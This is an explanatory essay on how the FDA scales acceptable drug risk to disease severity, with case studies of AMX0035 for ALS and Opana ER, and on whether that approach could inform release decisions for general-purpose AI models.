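# Severity-Scaled Risk Tolerance as a Model for Approving General-Purpose AI

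## How drug regulators trade risk against the severity of disease

Severity-scaled risk tolerance means accepting more risk, or more uncertainty, from a product when the need it meets is more serious and the alternatives are worse. Drug regulators have worked this way for decades. A highly toxic chemotherapy drug can win approval, while an equally toxic headache pill would not. Governments and companies face a similar choice when they decide which artificial intelligence (AI) models to release and on what terms. Whether the medical practice can guide that choice depends on why it works for drugs. The best-documented example is the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell in the country.

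### What FDA weighs

American law allows FDA to approve a new drug only if it is safe and effective for the use described on its label. This use, called the drug's indication, is the disease and the group of patients for which FDA approves the drug. Effectiveness requires "substantial evidence" that the drug does what its maker claims. Because every drug can cause harm, FDA takes "safe" to mean that the benefits outweigh the risks. FDA makes this judgment, called a benefit-risk assessment, for a specific indication.

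The agency describes its method in FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). Reviewers work through four headings:

- **Analysis of condition:** how the disease progresses, whom it affects, and how much disability or death it causes.
- **Current treatment options:** how well existing treatments work, and which patients cannot tolerate them or do not respond.
- **Benefit:** how large the drug's effect is, how long it lasts, and how much it matters to patients.
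- **Risk and risk management:** how severe, frequent and reversible the harms are, and whether warnings, monitoring or limits on supply would contain them.

Under each heading, the reviewer records the evidence and its uncertainties, then the conclusions and the reasons for them. A final summary weighs all of this. The framework doesn't produce a score, and FDA concedes that the result inevitably involves a "qualitative, subjective judgment".

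Reviewers consider severity under the first two headings, before they consider the drug itself. FDA may accept greater risk where patients have an unmet need, meaning a serious problem with no adequate treatment. It accepts less risk when there are many safer treatments, and also for preventive medicines, since the people taking them may be healthy. So even when a disease is severe, if a good treatment already exists, a dangerous new drug has to offer something that treatment lacks.

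The antifungal drug ketoconazole shows this trade-off clearly because the same tablet was once approved for both trivial and deadly infections. It can also destroy the liver. FDA (2013) cited a British study that put the risk of acute liver injury at about 1 in 500 patients, though the agency considered precise comparisons with similar drugs uncertain. Serious liver injury appeared unrelated to the dose, the length of treatment or the infection being treated. Someone with a fungal toenail infection therefore faced the same risk as someone with a fungal lung disease, but had much less to gain from treatment.

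| | Skin or nail infection | Life-threatening systemic infection |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Not life-threatening in an otherwise healthy person | Can kill |
| Current treatments | Several, including creams without the liver risk | Other antifungals have failed, or the patient cannot tolerate them |
| Benefit of the tablets | Relief from a minor complaint | A chance of survival |
| Risk of the tablets | Liver failure, adrenal problems, dangerous drug interactions | The same |
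| FDA's decision in 2013 | Indication removed | Indication kept, with liver tests before treatment and weekly during it |

### Two reasons for the rule

The FDA wrote the principle of accepting more risk for more severe diseases into regulation during the AIDS epidemic. In August 1988 Vice President George Bush, who chaired a task force on regulatory relief, asked the agency for faster procedures for drugs against life-threatening illness. The FDA issued them that October, effective immediately. They remain in force as sections 312.80 to 312.88 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, under the heading *Drugs Intended to Treat Life-threatening and Severely-debilitating Illnesses*. A disease counts as life-threatening if death is likely unless something interrupts its course, or if it can be fatal and the trials measure survival. It counts as severely debilitating if it causes major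 irreversible damage to health, such as blindness.

Section 312.80 gives two distinct reasons for flexibility. The first is that physicians and patients will generally accept greater risks from a treatment for a life-threatening illness than from a treatment for a less serious one. The second is that FDA must evaluate a drug's benefits in light of the severity of the disease it treats.

The second reason is largely arithmetic. Suppose a drug prevents half the deaths from a disease, but its side effects kill 3 patients in every 100. If the disease would kill 80 of those 100, the drug saves 40 and kills 3. If the disease would kill only 2, the drug saves 1 and kills 3. The attitude to risk is the same in both cases, but the sicker group has more to gain.

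FDA reasoned this way about zidovudine (AZT), the first drug approved against the AIDS virus and the model for the 1988 procedures. In the notice that introduced those procedures, *Investigational New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations* (1988), the agency judged that longer survival in advanced disease clearly outweighed the drug's significant side effects. It also warned that the balance might reverse at earlier stages of the disease, where patients lived much longer without treatment but the toxicity might be just as severe.

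The appeal to preferences is more limited, because a patient's willingness to take a risk justifies exposing only that patient to it. FDA also judges a drug's effect on the intended population as a whole, and will refuse one that would do more harm than good, even if some patients want it. If doctors can identify the patients most likely to benefit, FDA can narrow the indication to them.

### Known harm and missing evidence

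The severity of a disease affects regulators' standards in two ways. First, regulators tolerate more known harm when the disease is more severe. FDA wrote in 1988 that cancer drugs as a class are highly toxic, and that this is acceptable when they are the only available treatment and can improve survival or relieve intractable symptoms. The evidence in such a case may be excellent. The drug's effects on the body and the tumor are roughly known, so the patient accepts a bad but well-understood tradeoff.

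The other is tolerance of uncertainty, which means approving a drug on less evidence. The 1988 notice lists the two separately, as a relatively high level of known risk and some uncertainty about potential risk. In the 2023 guidance's section on uncertainty, FDA explains that it may accept more uncertainty about both benefits and risks when a disease is serious and the need is unmet. For rare diseases, it may accept smaller trials because there are too few patients for large ones. This part of the system is still changing. In October, FDA (2026) announced a Rare Disease Framework Initiative to rethink how companies develop drugs for these diseases.

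Zidovudine benefited from both kinds of tolerance. Drugs normally pass through three phases of human trials, the last with hundreds or thousands of patients. FDA approved zidovudine after a single well-controlled phase 2 trial because the effect on survival was dramatic. Approval came two years after the first human testing, compared with an average of eight. The precedent is narrower than it may seem, because the trial, though small by the usual standard, measured survival directly and showed a clear benefit. FDA cautioned that a drug with minor or inconsistent benefits might show no effect at such an early stage.

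FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 for serious or life-threatening illnesses, and Congress wrote it into law in 1997. This route goes further by letting a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Tumor shrinkage, for example, can stand in for longer life. The surrogate must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company then runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit exists, and FDA can require that trial to be underway before approval. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, FDA can withdraw the drug through an expedited procedure.

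The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* formally keeps the same standard of evidence as for any other drug, but loosens what the evidence has to show. For example, a company still needs substantial evidence that its cancer drug shrinks tumors, but it may rely on a reasonable prediction that smaller tumors will mean longer life.

That prediction can be wrong. FDA's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) acknowledges that patients may be exposed to safety risks from a drug that turns out to have no clinical benefit, and that smaller or shorter trials may reveal less about rare or delayed harms. *Accelerated approval* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports a major complaint about the program, that companies often complete the promised confirmatory trials late, and in some cases never.

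Accepting thinner evidence makes regulators more likely to approve a drug that does not work (false approval) and less likely to reject one that does (false rejection). A grave disease makes false rejection more harmful, since patients die while a useful drug waits, and a formula for setting the approval threshold can balance the two errors. But severity does not make a drug work. A toxic drug that works gives a dying patient something in return for the harm, whereas an unproven drug may give nothing, so the argument for approving it depends on how likely it is to work and how soon anyone will find out.

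The 1992 rules also introduced restricted distribution, which limits an approved product to certain prescribers, patients or organizations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Approval with restrictions to assure safe use*, FDA can confine an effective but dangerous drug to specially trained physicians or particular facilities, or make supply depend on a specified medical procedure. The restrictions must be in proportion to the specific safety concern. Restricted distribution is designed for known harms. It keeps a hazardous drug available to people for whom the benefit justifies the risk, but only once the drug has been shown to be effective.

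### Why apply the rule to AI?

General-purpose AI means an AI model that can do many different tasks and is not built for one stated use. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission, refers to a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The same model might write a birthday poem and help a chemist search for a new antibiotic.

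The drug rule is attractive because it takes benefits into account. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that AI developers mostly decide what risk is acceptable through capability thresholds. These are a form of release threshold, a level of capability or estimated risk at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold a model. Many developers also rely on marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what is already possible with existing models and tools. Neither method takes into account how badly people need the model. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, finds that general-purpose AI is already useful in healthcare, scientific research and education. If a model could speed the search for treatments for fatal diseases, a fixed limit on risk might keep it from people who would die waiting. AIDS patients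 could make the same complaint about slow drug approval.

Borrowing a standard from another industry would also be normal regulatory practice. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) finds that most regulators appear to have reviewed and copied thresholds already in use elsewhere, but it cautions that the benefits of AI may not resemble those of any other industry. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) says developers should justify any significant departure from other industries' norms, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. Some proposals also borrow the idea of an approval agency. *Certified Safe* (2024), for example, urges serious consideration of government approval for the most advanced models. But such an agency could exist without scaling its risk tolerance to need, and the scaling still requires justification.

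### Four conditions behind the drug rule

Four conditions make the FDA's practice defensible, though medicine satisfies none of them perfectly. Two give the regulator something definite to weigh, and the other two limit the damage and injustice when it misjudges.

A regulator can scale a drug's acceptable risk to the severity of a disease only after someone has specified which disease the drug is for. Ketoconazole tablets, for example, had one acceptable level of risk for toenail infections and another for systemic infections. However, the label does not fully control how doctors prescribe the drug. Three years after removing the skin and nail indication, FDA (2016) reported that doctors were still prescribing the tablets for those infections, and that one patient treated for a nail infection had died of liver failure. With general-purpose AI the difficulty begins earlier, because by definition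 it has no single use.

**A measured benefit.** Controlled trials measure how much good a drug does, and in whom. Patients' preferences can influence how FDA values that benefit, but they cannot replace substantial evidence that the drug works. Accelerated approval postpones part of the measurement, which is why the confirmatory trial matters so much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" for AI, in which a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risks in the world.

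The patient who takes a drug both stands to benefit from it and bears the risk of side effects. The Code of Federal Regulations requires informed consent even in trials of drugs for life-threatening illnesses, and once a drug is on sale, patients and their doctors can weigh the risks on its label. Third-party risk is different because it falls on people who neither use the product nor agreed to the risk. FDA does consider such harm for some products, including vaccines and opioid painkillers that may reach people without a prescription. But a patient's desperate need gives a stranger no reason to accept the danger. General-purpose AI can create this kind of risk, since the victim of a fraud or cyberattack carried out with a model may never have used it.

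A bad drug can kill many people, but it harms them through individual doses, so the harm is bounded and someone can stop it. A doctor can halt treatment, as the FDA advises when liver tests worsen in a patient taking ketoconazole, and the agency can withdraw approval. Stopping prevents further injuries, though some damaged livers never recover. Developers of an open-weight AI model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, cannot recall it once they have published it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends a wider margin of safety the more consequential and irreversible the possible harm. If a model meets a grave need but also threatens irreversible damage, the need raises the acceptable level of risk while the threat lowers it.

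## A drug for ALS approved on thin evidence

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Patients gradually lose the ability to move, speak and breathe, and half of them die within about two years of diagnosis. Existing drugs help only a little, so the argument for approving a new one on less evidence is about as strong as it gets. In September 2022 FDA approved a drug called AMX0035 for ALS after one small trial. In April 2024 the manufacturer began withdrawing it, because a larger trial had found no benefit.

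### One small trial

AMX0035, sold in the United States as Relyvrio, is a powder that combines two compounds, sodium phenylbutyrate and taurursodiol. Its developer, Amylyx Pharmaceuticals, tested it in a phase 2 trial called CENTAUR. Of the 137 patients, 89 received the drug and 48 a placebo. The main measure was a 48-point scale of everyday functions such as speaking and walking, on which ALS patients steadily lose points.

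FDA (2022) summarized the results in a briefing document for its outside advisers. After 24 weeks, patients on the drug scored 2.32 points better than those on placebo. The p-value was 0.034, meaning that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 if the drug did nothing. FDA agreed that the difference was statistically significant but objected that the analysis did not properly account for patients who died during the trial.

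The survival data also favored the drug. After the 24 weeks, patients in both groups could take AMX0035. Those who had started on it lived a median of 23.5 months, compared with 18.7 months for those who had started on placebo. But many patients dropped out of this second stage, and the two groups had differed somewhat from the start. Amylyx also had not said in advance that it would test survival.

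FDA usually expects two successful trials, but it can accept one if the result is highly persuasive or if other evidence confirms it. According to FDA's slides for its advisers, the agency told Amylyx in 2020 that CENTAUR did not look adequate by itself, and in 2021 it again recommended a phase 3 trial. Amylyx started one, called PHOENIX, with a target of 600 patients and results due in late 2023 or early 2024. Many patients could not expect to live that long. BioCentury reports that FDA relented under intense criticism from patients and accepted an application based on the phase 2 data.

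### Two votes

On March 30, 2022, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the data established that AMX0035 was effective. Four members voted yes and six voted no.

Amylyx then sent FDA more analyses but no new data from CENTAUR. One analysis compared the treated patients with survival predictions based on the records of more than 10,000 European patients. It put the gain in survival at 9.9 months, about twice the original estimate. FDA's reviewers replied that the European patients had not been in a trial and might have differed from the CENTAUR patients in ways nobody had measured. Amylyx also submitted biological measurements from a trial in Alzheimer's disease, but their relevance to ALS was unclear.

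FDA called the committee back on September 7. Billy Dunn, who led the agency's neuroscience office, opened the meeting by defending flexibility (FDA, 2022, transcript). For a grave disease with few treatments, he argued, the agency should be more willing to risk approving a drug that does not work and less willing to risk rejecting one that does. He pointed out that FDA had done this for ALS before. It approved riluzole in 1995 after two trials that had failed on their planned analyses, and described the evidence in its approval memo as "far from strong". In 2017 it approved edaravone after a single Japanese trial. These precedents show that FDA was being consistent, but also that one lenient approval can become an argument for the next.

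Dunn also asked Amylyx to promise to withdraw the drug if PHOENIX failed, and the company agreed. Pink Sheet's *Regulatory Flexibility* (2022) describes this pledge as a backstop for approval based on one study. The committee then voted 7 to 2 in favor.

The wording of the question had changed too. In March, members were asked whether the drug worked. In September, FDA asked whether the evidence was sufficient to support approval, and told members they could consider the seriousness of ALS, the unmet need and the ongoing trial. Members could therefore vote yes even if they thought the drug's effectiveness was unproven. According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022), several members who voted yes cited the severity of the disease and the testimony of patients and families. Some members were also reassured that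 the drug seemed unlikely to hurt anyone even if PHOENIX failed. The two who voted no acknowledged the need, but said that one flawed study and analyses devised after the fact were not substantial evidence.

Pink Sheet's *Tolerating False Positives* reports that members of Congress from both parties were pressing FDA to approve ALS drugs. The consumer group Public Citizen (2022) urged FDA to refuse approval, arguing that the agency's own reviewers had found serious problems with the evidence.

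The FDA approved AMX0035 on September 29. Sasinowski and Valentine (2022), whose law firm had advised Amylyx, quote the agency's summary review at length in *A Historic Day in Drug Development* and praise the decision. The reviewers conceded that more doubt remained than usual after a finding of substantial evidence, but concluded that "this level of uncertainty is acceptable in this instance" because ALS is fatal and the need was great. They accepted missing evidence, not known harm. Drug Discovery and Development reports that they judged the benefits to outweigh the risks partly because patients tolerated the drug well.

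### The larger trial

PHOENIX enrolled 664 adults and followed them for 48 weeks. Amylyx (2024) announced in March 2024 that the trial had found no significant difference between drug and placebo (p = 0.667). The Hospitalist reports that patients declined by 14.98 points on the drug and 15.32 on placebo, a difference of about a third of a point. CENTAUR had found a difference of more than two points in half the time. None of the secondary measures showed a significant benefit either.

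*Current and emerging therapeutic strategies for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, a review, suggests that the two trials may have disagreed partly because PHOENIX had a longer placebo period and more varied patients. Amylyx's results make the difference in patients a less likely explanation, because the drug also failed among PHOENIX patients who would have qualified for CENTAUR. The simplest explanation is that CENTAUR's result was largely chance. Only 57% of patients in each group completed the 48 weeks of PHOENIX, so a small benefit remains possible, but it would be far smaller than the one CENTAUR suggested.

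On April 4, 2024, Amylyx (2024) said it had begun withdrawing AMX0035 in the United States and Canada. New patients could no longer get the drug from that day, but existing patients who wanted to continue could receive it free. It had been on the American market for about 18 months. European patients had never had general access because the European Medicines Agency rejected the drug in October 2023, as Clinical Trials Arena reports.

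### Calculating how much doubt to accept

The FDA used judgment to decide how much uncertainty ALS patients should bear. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) had proposed a way to calculate it. The calculation starts with the false-approval rate, the share of useless drugs that would pass a trial by luck. The customary limit on this rate is 2.5%, whatever the disease. The false-approval rate differs from the share of approved drugs that are useless, which also depends on how many useless drugs companies test.

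Montazerhodjat and Lo assign one value to the harm a false approval does to patients' health and another to the harm done by a false rejection. They multiply each value by the probability of that error and add the harm that occurs during the trial, when some participants take a useless drug or everyone else waits for a good one. Then they look for the trial size and approval threshold that minimize the total.

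A simplified example shows how the threshold depends on the loss from each kind of error. Suppose a trial produces a single score, z. If the drug does nothing, z follows a standard bell curve centered on 0, written N(0,1). If the drug works, z follows the same curve centered on a higher number, d, written N(d,1). Before the trial, the drug is equally likely to work or not. Call the loss from approving a drug that does nothing c1 and the loss from rejecting a drug that works c2.

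Approval is the better choice when the probability that the drug is useless, multiplied by c1, is less than the probability that it works, multiplied by c2. A working drug is exp(dz − d²/2) times as likely as a useless one to produce a given score. The regulator should therefore approve when that ratio exceeds c1/c2. Taking logarithms gives the rule:

z > d/2 + ln(c1/c2)/d

Let d be 2.8. A trial of that strength, held to the customary 2.5% limit, would detect a working drug 80% of the time.

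| Relative cost of the errors | Approve if z exceeds | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (c1 = c2) | 1.40 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| False rejection five times worse (c2 = 5c1) | 0.83 | 20.5% | 2.4% |
| False approval five times worse (c1 = 5c2) | 1.97 | 2.4% | 20.5% |

If rejecting an effective drug does five times as much harm as approving a useless one, the regulator should approve any drug with more than a 1-in-6 chance of working. By the same formula, the customary 2.5% limit is the best choice in a trial of this strength only if approving a useless drug does nearly five times as much harm as rejecting an effective one. That assumption may be reasonable for a headache pill, but it is hard to defend for a fairly safe drug against a fatal disease.

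Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated an optimal false-approval rate of 27.9% for pancreatic cancer. They treated false rejection as about ten times as harmful as false approval, and their ideal trial has a d of about 2.8. With those values, the simple formula gives almost the same answer. Their optimal rate for prostate cancer was 1.2%, which is stricter than the customary rate. Prostate cancer is less severe on average, but that explains only part of the strictness. The optimal trial is also much larger, with 2,414 patients in each group compared with 1,027 for pancreatic cancer. A larger trial separates good drugs from useless ones more clearly, so the regulator can be strict without rejecting many good ones.

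The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

### Where the costs come from

Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated the harms of false rejection and false approval from national statistics on the burden of disease. For false rejection, they added a disease's deaths to the years patients lived with disability, weighted by how disabling the condition was, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. This gave a severity score of 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. For false approval, they applied the same calculation to injuries from medical treatment in general and got 0.07, which they used for every drug.

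That single figure is convenient but crude, since it implies that a harsh chemotherapy drug and AMX0035 have the same side effects. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that results from earlier trials could provide a better figure for each drug.

A less obvious flaw is that the cost of false rejection is based on how bad the disease is, when patients denied a good drug lose only the improvement it would have brought. Few drugs for fatal diseases are cures. If a working drug would remove a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the ten-to-one cost ratio becomes one to one, and the optimal false-approval rate in the illustration above falls from 28% to 8%. The severity of a disease therefore justifies a lenient threshold only to the extent that the drug could reduce the disease's burden.

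The optimum also depends heavily on how likely the drug is to work before it is tested. If that chance is 60% instead of 50% for a pancreatic cancer drug, Montazerhodjat and Lo's optimal false-positive rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, so more than half of all useless drugs would pass.

Asking patients is one way to better weigh the harm of a wrong approval against that of a wrong rejection. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) draws on a survey in which heart failure patients chose between imaginary devices with different mixes of longer life, better physical function, complications and risk of death. The researchers used these choices to work out how much extra risk patients would accept for a given benefit. FDA staff co-wrote the paper, and device makers helped pay for the work. For a trial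 with 600 patients in each group, the optimal false-approval rate was 3.2%, slightly above the customary 2.5%. For riskier devices or more cautious patients, it could fall below 2.5%. Earlier studies had applied the method to devices for obesity, Parkinson's disease and kidney failure.

So listening to patients does not always mean lowering the standard for approval. A survey provides evidence of what patients value, so statisticians don't have to guess, and it can show that people with the same disease disagree. Still, ALS patients may be right to place a high value on an extra five months of life but mistaken in believing that AMX0035 provides it.

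Researchers who count different harms reach very different thresholds for the same disease. UCLA Anderson Review's *A Tool to Make FDA Drug Approval Practices Transparent* compares two thresholds for breast cancer. A 2017 study that applied the method to 23 cancers arrived at 17.6%, while a model by Fernanda Bravo, Taylor Corcoran and Elisa Long gave 4.6%. Their model accounts for 14 factors, including how many other drugs are in development and how long a useless drug stays in use before a better one replaces it. It gave 6.3% for HIV, where fewer new drugs were on the way, and 2.3% for high blood pressure. Bravo and her coauthors attribute most of the breast cancer gap to these effects on the wider system, since a useless drug does more damage if it delays a useful one.

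### What the method recommended for AMX0035

Researchers also applied the method to CENTAUR. Their main estimate of the optimal false-approval rate was 15.4%, ranging from 2.6% to 26.3% depending on how large an effect they assumed a working drug would have. They compared CENTAUR's p-value of about 3% with that estimate and concluded that the evidence supported approval.

The 15.4% threshold was determined by the researchers' 80% cap on the trial's chance of detecting a working drug, so it doesn't measure how serious ALS is. The threshold was the same whether they treated a false rejection as about 4 times or about 17 times as bad as a false approval. Without the cap, the optimal threshold would have been more lenient.

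They also assumed that AMX0035 had a 50% chance of working. Most ALS drugs fail, and they considered a 5% chance too, but thought it might be too pessimistic given the early evidence for this drug. That evidence included CENTAUR's results, so using the 50% figure to judge those same results counts the data twice.

Still, approval looks reasonable even if the drug started with only a 5% chance of working, provided that CENTAUR's result is taken at face value. In the simplified illustration, a p-value of 0.034 in the drug's favor corresponds to a z of about 2.1, which a working drug would produce about 7.5 times as often as a useless one. That result would raise a 50% chance of working to 88%, and a 5% chance to 28%. Even 28% is above the 1-in-6 threshold for approval that applies when false rejection is five times as bad as false approval.

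FDA's reviewers questioned whether the result was reliable. They worried about how the analysis treated deaths, and about patients who started other ALS medicines during the trial, more of whom were in the group taking AMX0035. The formula accounts for chance error in a sound trial, but not for flaws that make a useless drug look good. A more lenient threshold makes such flaws more dangerous, because a small bias is then enough to get a drug approved.

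The real obstacle for AMX0035 was the lack of a second trial. CENTAUR had already met the 2.5% limit, which counts only lucky results in the drug's favor and is equivalent to 5% when luck in either direction counts, as it did in CENTAUR's p-value. If FDA requires two independent trials and each lets through 2.5% of useless drugs, only about 1 useless drug in 1,600 will pass both. With one trial, 1 in 40 will pass. Unless the survival data added a good deal of evidence, FDA relaxed its usual standard for AMX0035 by much more than the step from 2.5% to 15.4% suggests.

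### Whether the failure discredits the rule

The ALS Association, a patient group, stood by its support for early approval after PHOENIX failed. It argued that the drug was safe, that the phase 2 results were positive, and that if PHOENIX had succeeded, waiting for its results would have left thousands of people without a life-extending treatment for more than two years. The association was right to judge the decision by what FDA knew in 2022 and by what would have happened whether the trial succeeded or failed. A regulator who accepts a higher risk of false approval will sometimes approve a useless drug, so one such approval does not prove the policy wrong.

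If regulators used the 15.4% threshold and trials detected 80% of working drugs, the share of approved drugs that are useless would depend on how many of the drugs companies test actually work. If half of them work, about one in six approved drugs would be useless, and if only one in 20 works, nearly four in five would be. FDA could find out which case is closer to the truth by tracking every drug it approves this way through a later trial. Wrongly rejected drugs are harder to count, because companies often abandon a drug after rejection and nobody learns whether it would have worked.

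AMX0035 exposes a gap in the formula. Montazerhodjat and Lo's version counts side effects as the only harm from a false approval, so as a drug's side effects approach zero, the formula recommends approving almost anything. Yet a harmless drug that doesn't work still costs money. *ALS Patients Lose Another Treatment Option* reports that AMX0035's sales in 2023 exceeded $380 million. FDA told its advisers that price was not relevant, so neither the agency's judgment nor the formula included this cost. Patients may also put off joining trials of other drugs, and losing a year this way is serious for people with about two years to live.

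Lenient approval can also weaken later evidence. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. PHOENIX avoided much of this problem because it had enrolled more than half its patients before the approval. Some supporters of the decision-analysis approach would address the problem by giving such drugs a temporary license that expires after two or three years unless new data confirm that they work.

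### Which conditions held

FDA approved AMX0035 for only one use, the treatment of ALS in adults, so the failure of the PHOENIX trial counted against that use. Amylyx was also testing the drug in another brain disease, progressive supranuclear palsy, and had to show a benefit there separately. It could not, and *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration therapeutic development pipeline* reports that the company stopped the palsy trial after an interim analysis.

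The patients who took the medical risk were also the ones who hoped to benefit, and many had campaigned for the chance to take the drug. Its main side effects were stomach and bowel problems. It posed no health risk to anyone who didn't take it, though insurers and others who helped pay for it bore some of the financial loss.

When FDA approved AMX0035, it had only a weak measurement of the drug's benefit, and it knew that a much better one was about 18 months away.

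That gamble was tolerable largely because the drug was safe enough that a mistaken approval would injure few people, and because PHOENIX was likely to reveal the mistake so that someone could stop sales. Enforcement was the weak point. AMX0035 had not gone through accelerated approval, so FDA could not have used that program's faster procedure to remove it. Canada had attached conditions to its own approval, while FDA relied on a spoken promise from a company with little else to sell. Amylyx kept the promise and announced on the same day that it would cut about 70% of its staff.

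## Opana ER, a painkiller withdrawn for harm to people it was not prescribed for

Opana ER relieved pain in patients who took it as directed, but other people injected it and spread HIV by sharing syringes. AMX0035, by contrast, did not help the patients who took it but endangered nobody else. In June 2017 FDA asked Opana ER's manufacturer to stop selling it. The agency said it had never before tried to take an opioid painkiller off the market because of the consequences of abuse (FDA, 2017).

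### A tablet that was harder to crush

Opana ER contained oxymorphone, an opioid roughly ten times as potent as morphine when injected. Each extended-release (ER) tablet released the drug slowly over about 12 hours. The FDA approved it in 2006 for moderate-to-severe pain in patients who needed an opioid around the clock for an extended period. *Regulatory History of Opana ER*, a set of FDA staff slides (Fields, 2017), reports that the manufacturer, Endo Pharmaceuticals, had measured the drug's benefit in two controlled trials in patients with chronic low back pain and collected safety data on more than 2,000 people.

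The body absorbs only about a tenth of the oxymorphone a person swallows, so each tablet has to contain far more of the drug than reaches the bloodstream. Someone who crushes the tablet and snorts or injects it can absorb much more, and all at once. The original label warned that this could be fatal.

Endo redesigned the tablet with polyethylene oxide, a polymer that makes the tablet hard to crush and turns it into a thick gel when wet. FDA approved the new version in December 2011, and it replaced the old one early in 2012. However, FDA did not let Endo describe the new version as abuse-deterrent, because the company's studies did not support the claim.

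Endo also had a commercial reason to prefer the new tablet. In 2012 Endo asked FDA to rule that the company had withdrawn the original for safety reasons, which would have forced generic copies off the market. WGBH's *Dangers of Opana Opioid Painkiller Outweigh Benefits, FDA Panel Says* (2017) reports that Endo expected generic competition to cut its annual sales by up to $135 million. FDA refused in 2013, saying there was too little data to conclude that the original carried a greater risk of abuse, and the generics stayed on sale.

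The redesign made snorting less appealing. In one trial, 38 recreational opioid users rated how much they liked each drug on a 100-point scale, where 50 was neutral. Their peak ratings averaged 70 for crushed Opana ER and 88 for the same dose of pure oxymorphone.

A laboratory test that Endo submitted in 2010 was an early sign that the new tablet, designed to resist snorting, might be easier to inject than the original. Testers drew 26% of the drug from a new tablet into a syringe, compared with 0.4% from an original one. This was only one comparison under one set of conditions, and generic copies of the original later yielded an even larger share of their drug than the new tablets did. FDA's laboratory confirmed in 2016 that it could make solutions strong enough to produce a high. An agency pharmacologist concluded that these findings might predict a shift to injection, but the shift had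 already happened by then.

A side effect such as ketoconazole's liver damage occurs in a certain share of patients whatever anyone intends, but people who misuse a drug respond to obstacles, as do people who use AI models for hacking. A test of whether a safeguard blocks one kind of misuse can therefore miss a more dangerous kind that takes its place.

### The outbreak in Scott County

Doctors in Scott County, a rural area in southeastern Indiana, diagnosed only five HIV infections from 2004 through 2013. In January 2015, state health workers found a cluster of 11 infections, all in people who said they had injected extended-release oxymorphone.

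Published counts of the outbreak differ mostly because they stop at different dates:

| Source | Period covered | HIV infections |
|---|---|---|
| Conrad, Bradley and colleagues (2015), in *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* | To April 21, 2015 | 135, including 6 awaiting confirmation |
| Peters and colleagues (2016), in *HIV Infection Linked to Injection Use of Oxymorphone in Indiana* | November 18, 2014 to November 1, 2015 | 181 |
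| Pew Charitable Trusts (2025) | The year of the outbreak | 200 |
| WFYI's *Ten years after Scott County's historic HIV outbreak* | The whole outbreak | More than 230 |

The best-documented figure, 181, includes 19 people who lived outside the county but had links to the outbreak. The other 162 were about 1.1% of the county's adults aged 18 to 65. Peters and colleagues sequenced the virus from 159 patients and found that 157 had closely related strains, so a single strain had spread rapidly through one network. Of the 181 patients, 159 had injected oxymorphone in the previous year and 167 had hepatitis C, which some had caught before the outbreak.

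The role of the redesigned tablet is less certain. Conrad and colleagues reported early in the investigation that people most often injected 40 mg tablets that were not designed to resist crushing. Since the original Opana ER had left the market three years earlier, many of these were probably generic copies. The FDA later linked the outbreak to the redesigned brand. If the early report is right, the outbreak is clear evidence that extended-release oxymorphone was dangerous in this community, but weaker evidence that the redesign made it dangerous.

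Most of the infected people had used the product themselves, so they were also not third parties in the strict sense. Of the 181, 173 reported injecting drugs. The justification for approving a risky drug did not cover them, since no doctor had weighed their pain against their risk and they did not share in the drug's benefit to patients. But they had knowingly taken some of the risk, unlike a child who finds a relative's tablets or someone who catches HIV from a partner they didn't know injected drugs.

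The tablets were only one cause of the outbreak. Indiana law prohibited syringe exchanges, and the community had lost its free HIV testing when a clinic closed in 2013. After the governor declared an emergency in March 2015, the county opened the state's first exchange, which had handed out more than 97,000 sterile syringes by the end of October. Doctors also began treating patients locally. New diagnoses peaked that spring and had largely tailed off by autumn, almost two years before Opana ER left the market. Within five years, the county had one new infection a year, according to Pew Charitable Trusts.

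Public health workers contained the harm with syringes, testing and treatment, but the drug's withdrawal came too late to help. Those already infected will need treatment for life. The county closed its syringe exchange in 2021. According to a former exchange worker quoted by WFYI, testing has since fallen, so nobody knows whether infections have risen again.

### The vote to withdraw

In March 2017, the FDA asked a joint meeting of two advisory committees whether the benefits of the redesigned Opana ER still outweighed its risks. Eighteen members voted no, eight voted yes and one abstained. One member, Jane Acri, said the tablet's abuse-deterrent features had led to "unintended consequences".

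The majority disagreed about the remedy. Citeline's *Opana ER Looking At REMS* reports that some members wanted FDA to remove the drug, while others would have accepted strict limits on prescribing. *FDA Calls to Remove Endo Opioid From US Market* (Brennan, 2017) reports that FDA asked Endo on June 8 to remove the drug and was prepared to withdraw approval formally if Endo refused. Endo agreed on July 6 but maintained that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks when appropriate patients used it as intended.

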